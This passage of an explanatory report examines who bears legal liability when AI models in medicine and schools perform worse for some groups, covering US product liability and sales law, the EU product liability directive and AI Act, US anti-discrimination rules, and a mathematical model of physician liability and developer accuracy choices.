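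Courts in some states instead ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A woman could argue that she expected a model that reads scans to work as well for her as for a man. The test suits complaints about performance gaps, but few consumers know how often to expect such a model to miss disease, and some courts avoid the test for complicated products.

Failure to warn may be the easiest claim to bring when a model performs worse for some groups, because a table of results for each group would cost the developer little. Makers of medical products can usually warn the doctor instead of the patient. Few radiology products have published results by race. Some developers may not know how their products perform, but that is a weak defence if an ordinary test would have revealed the problem.

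All of these claims normally require physical injury or damage to property. If ChatGPT Health wrongly told someone having a severe asthma attack to wait, and he suffered brain damage, he would qualify. A student falsely accused of cheating could lose a degree and a career and still not qualify, because courts mostly reject product liability claims for purely financial loss and are reluctant to compensate distress alone.

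### The promise that goods are fit for their purpose

Sales law is closer to the everyday meaning of "defective". In nearly every state, the Uniform Commercial Code implies a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller has reason to know that the buyer wants the goods for a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgment, they must suit that purpose too. If the goods fall short on either count, the buyer can recover financial losses.

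A hospital could reasonably have argued that the risk score was unfit for its purpose if it had told the seller it wanted to find its sickest patients and had relied on the seller's advice. The promise that a product is fit for ordinary purposes would have helped less, because courts judge it partly by what the trade accepts, and the trade accepted cost as the standard.

Sales law is a poor remedy for people assessed with a model, because the seller makes its promises to the buyer, and a patient or student usually bought nothing. Sellers can also disclaim these promises in the contract, as software companies commonly do. And the Code covers goods, so it may not apply to a model that a hospital uses over the internet but does not own.

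### Software as a product in American courts

A court has to accept that software is a product before it considers whether the design is defective. *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) concerned a risk score that New Jersey judges used when deciding whom to release before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation that developed the score after a released man allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the score wasn't a product under New Jersey law, because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and because the score was information and guidance, not a tangible object. Similar reasoning might protect Wisconsin's dropout system, which the state built and gave to its own schools.

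*Garcia v. Character Technologies* reached the opposite result. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product, but the ruling doesn't bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had decided whether the design was defective.

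When a chatbot gives medical advice, its design is hard to separate from the ideas it expresses. If it tells a patient to wait two days before seeking care, the harm comes from what the answer says. But if it gives nearly everyone with the same symptoms the same bad answer, the design appears to be at fault.

The proposed AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. People could then sue developers over unsafe designs and inadequate warnings, even in states whose courts don't treat software as a product.

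### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to 8 December.

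Each member state has to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to the law firm Covington (2025), which expects the new rules to bring more claims. In June 2026, another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), found that the 27 states were at very different stages and that Hungary had already finished. If a state is late, a patient there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on the existing national law.

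When courts judge whether a product is as safe as the public may expect, they have to consider the needs of the group it is meant for. The public would presumably expect an AI model sold to read X-rays for all adults to work for women, so if it missed disease much more often in women than in men, that could help prove a defect. A rival model's lower miss rate would not be enough to prove one, because a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

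According to the preamble to the European Union's directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A package insert like the one Roller and colleagues propose alone would therefore not protect a developer whose model misses half the cases in one group.

The directive makes it easier for an injured person to prove a case about software she cannot inspect. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results by sex or race. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. If the developer never ran such tests, it has no results to disclose, but the court must still presume a defect when one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can try to rebut either presumption. It can't reduce what it owes the patient by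 arguing that a doctor should have caught the mistake.

Developers can defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This would be hard to prove for most performance gaps, since anyone with enough data can easily compare error rates between groups.

The directive still leaves out most of the harms biased models cause in schools. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't trigger liability by themselves. A student whom a detector wrongly flags could therefore claim only if the accusation made her ill, and she would still have to show that the detector was unsafe, not just inaccurate. A hospital that wasted money on a bad model can't claim, because only individuals can.

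It is also unclear how the directive applies to a chatbot's answers, because it treats AI systems as products but not information. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled, under the previous directive, that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that bad medical advice from an LLM is also information rather than a product. The argument seems weak because a health chatbot, unlike a newspaper column, assesses each user's symptoms.

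The EU AI Act regulates products before they injure anyone. Its high-risk category includes many medical devices, software for emergency triage, and systems that mark students' work or decide admissions. The category also includes systems that detect cheating during tests, though it is unclear whether this covers a detector used on homework. Developers of high-risk systems must use suitably representative data and look for biases that could cause harm or discrimination. They must also tell buyers how accurate the system is, including for particular groups where appropriate, but the Act does not require equal accuracy across groups.

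These duties were originally to apply to education systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. They therefore do not yet bind makers of medical devices, and probably do not bind makers of education software either. Once they apply, they could help injured patients, because courts must presume a defect when a product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.

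### Hospitals' duties under American discrimination law

American discrimination law mainly regulates the hospital that uses a model, not the company that develops it. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A federal regulation, § 92.210 of *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), applies this ban to tools that support clinical decisions, from AI to paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these traits, and to reduce the risk that using them will lead to discrimination.

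What counts as reasonable depends on the provider. The Office for Civil Rights at the US health department (HHS) explained the rule in a letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). The office expected more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. It suggested that providers ask vendors about a tool's inputs, audit the tools they use and let staff override them, but it did not make any particular step compulsory.

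A duty based on a model's inputs can miss biased models, because a model can be biased without being given anyone's race or sex, as some chest X-ray models are. In the letter, however, the office treats pulse oximeters as tools that may need mitigation, even though nobody enters the patient's race. These devices measure blood oxygen through the skin and can give readings that are too high for patients of colour. The office may therefore apply the duty more broadly than the wording suggests.

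The rule could also discourage useful inputs. The diabetes model benefited Asian volunteers much more when it included ethnicity, but the letter warns that race may attract more scrutiny than age. A cautious hospital might choose the version without ethnicity and serve its Asian patients worse. The rule doesn't require hospitals to leave ethnicity out, and a hospital could defend the version that includes it by showing whom it helps.

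§ 92.210 still seems to be in force in late 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the wider rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the other provisions remain in force, and § 92.210 is not on the list of affected provisions.

However, enforcement may be weaker than the text suggests. In July 2026 the health department, HHS, ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI, the main federal law against racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. A neutral policy has a disparate impact when its effects are unequal, even if nobody intended them. HHS will still consider statistical gaps as possible evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) points out that the change is limited to Title VI, and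 HHS did not mention § 92.210 when announcing it. But the same office enforces both, and a hospital that unknowingly buys a biased risk score clearly does not intend the harm that results. For such products, the duty to look for bias and reduce it may now matter more than the general ban.

### Schools and unintended bias

No equivalent of § 92.210 applies to schools, and the general rules have become weaker. The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) ended disparate-impact liability for schools on 24 July 2026. A 2001 Supreme Court ruling had already barred students from suing under Title VI over unintended effects, so they depended on the department to act for them. If a detector wrongly flags more English learners and nobody intended it to, Title VI now offers them little help, though state law may offer more.

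Under the change, a student could challenge a system like Wisconsin's, which used race as an input, as intentional different treatment, without relying on the gap in false alarms. Removing race would have weakened her case, even though most of the gap would probably have remained because graduation rates were unequal. Federal law therefore gives schools more reason to check a model's inputs than to check its mistakes.

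### What happens when the physician bears the liability

§ 92.210 puts the legal risk on providers, although developers decide how accurate an AI model is for each group. *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how this affects providers and developers. The mathematical model has one firm, one physician, and an advantaged and a disadvantaged group of patients. It uses no data from real hospitals, so it can show what might happen but not how likely it is.

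Each patient needs one of two treatments. The physician has an initial opinion about which is right, and consults the AI only if she is unsure enough for its answer to be worth having. Using it costs the patient something, such as a fee, and earns the physician something, such as a payment from an insurer. If the AI is less accurate for disadvantaged patients and she follows its wrong advice for one of them, she also bears a liability cost. She uses AI for these shares of patients:

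advantaged: 2ρ − 1 − 2(c − θr)/b

disadvantaged: 2ρ − 1 − 2(c − θr)/b − 2(1 − ρ)θℓ/b

Here ρ is the AI's accuracy for the group, b the value of the right treatment, c the patient's cost, r the physician's reward, ℓ the liability for an error, and θ the weight the physician gives her own interests. The extra term for disadvantaged patients is the expected cost of liability. If accuracy stays the same, increasing liability always leads her to use AI for fewer disadvantaged patients.

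But accuracy changes, because the firm earns a fee for each use. Accuracy for disadvantaged patients costs the firm more, so without liability it provides less accuracy for them. As liability rises, the physician becomes more sensitive to errors in this group, which gives the firm a reason to reduce those errors. The firm can also remove the liability by making accuracy equal for both groups, and at some point this becomes more profitable.

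The table applies the formulas to one of the paper's numerical examples. It gives liability as a share of the value of the right treatment. The gain is how much patients benefit, on average, from the physician having the AI, on a scale where the right treatment is worth 100 points.

| Liability | Accuracy (advantaged / disadvantaged) | AI use (advantaged / disadvantaged) | Gain (advantaged / disadvantaged) |
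|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% / 66% | 79% / 31% | 11.2 / 0.7 |
| Just under 22% | 90% / 70% | 79% / 24% | 11.2 / 1.8 |
| Above about 22% | 76% / 76% | 50% / 50% | 3.5 / 3.5 |

Moderate liability reduces AI use for disadvantaged patients from 31% to 24%, as critics of § 92.210 feared, but it leaves these patients better off. Without liability, the physician used a mediocre tool too often because she profited from it. Liability made her more selective and made the firm improve the tool. Lower use won't always accompany better care, but this case shows that a fall in use is weak evidence of harm.

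Higher liability makes the firm switch to equal accuracy for both groups. AI use for disadvantaged patients doubles, and they benefit. But the firm equalizes accuracy partly by cutting it for advantaged patients from 90% to 76%, so they lose more than two-thirds of their benefit.

Use can also recover before the switch, if improved accuracy outweighs the physician's fear of liability. In the paper's example, use for disadvantaged patients falls from 37.9% to 37.8%, rises slightly to 38.7% just before the switch, and then jumps to 57% after it.

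### Why mandated equal accuracy can hurt both groups

A government could also require equal accuracy directly. Luan and colleagues prove that this can make both groups worse off, even when liability is close to zero. Suppose using the AI costs a patient 15 points and the physician values her reward at 12. The disadvantaged group is half the size of the other, and accuracy for it costs one and a half times as much. With a suitable fee, the paper's formulas give these results:

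| | Accuracy | AI use | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, no mandate | 80% | 54% | 0.81 |
| Disadvantaged, no mandate | 60% | 14% | −1.19 |
| Either group, with mandate | 68% | 30% | −1.35 |

Suppose a physician thinks both treatments are equally likely to be right for a disadvantaged patient. The patient can expect 50 points without AI. With a 60% accurate tool, he can expect 45, which is 60 minus the 15 points lost by using it. The physician uses it anyway, because her reward brings her total to 57. The mandate raises this patient's expected result to 53, so he benefits. But the physician now uses AI for twice as many disadvantaged patients, including some whose treatment she was already 60% sure about. Those patients could have expected 60 points without AI and now can expect 53, and their losses outweigh the gains of patients like the first one.

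Advantaged patients lose because their tool, which was worth having at 80% accuracy, drops to 68% and then does more harm than good on average.

The harm to disadvantaged patients depends on the physician's reward for using the AI. In the example, the AI was already a bad product for them before the mandate. More generally, when liability is close to zero, the formulas imply that a mandate can hurt this group on average only if the original tool wasn't worth its cost even to the patients whose treatment the physician was most unsure about. Without the reward, she would use the AI only where she expected it to help, and a more accurate tool could not make disadvantaged patients worse off. The example is a stronger argument against paying physicians for each use than against requiring equal accuracy. Luan and colleagues recommend changing how insurers pay for AI and monitoring how physicians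 use it.

The liability results also depend on two other assumptions. The model assumes that the physician has no liability if the AI is equally accurate for every group but is fully exposed if there is any gap, which is why the firm switches so suddenly. But § 92.210 requires reasonable efforts, so a hospital could keep an unequal tool and comply by training staff and checking the tool's results. The model also assumes that the physician knows exactly how accurate the AI is for each group, which is rarely possible with products on sale. If she didn't know, she could not respond to improvements, and the firm would have less reason to make them.

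In the model, the firm never pays for an injury. Under the EU directive, a developer may have to compensate a patient injured by its defective product, so it has a reason to improve the product for disadvantaged patients even if doctors would keep using it. It also has less reason to lower accuracy for everyone else, because those patients can sue too.
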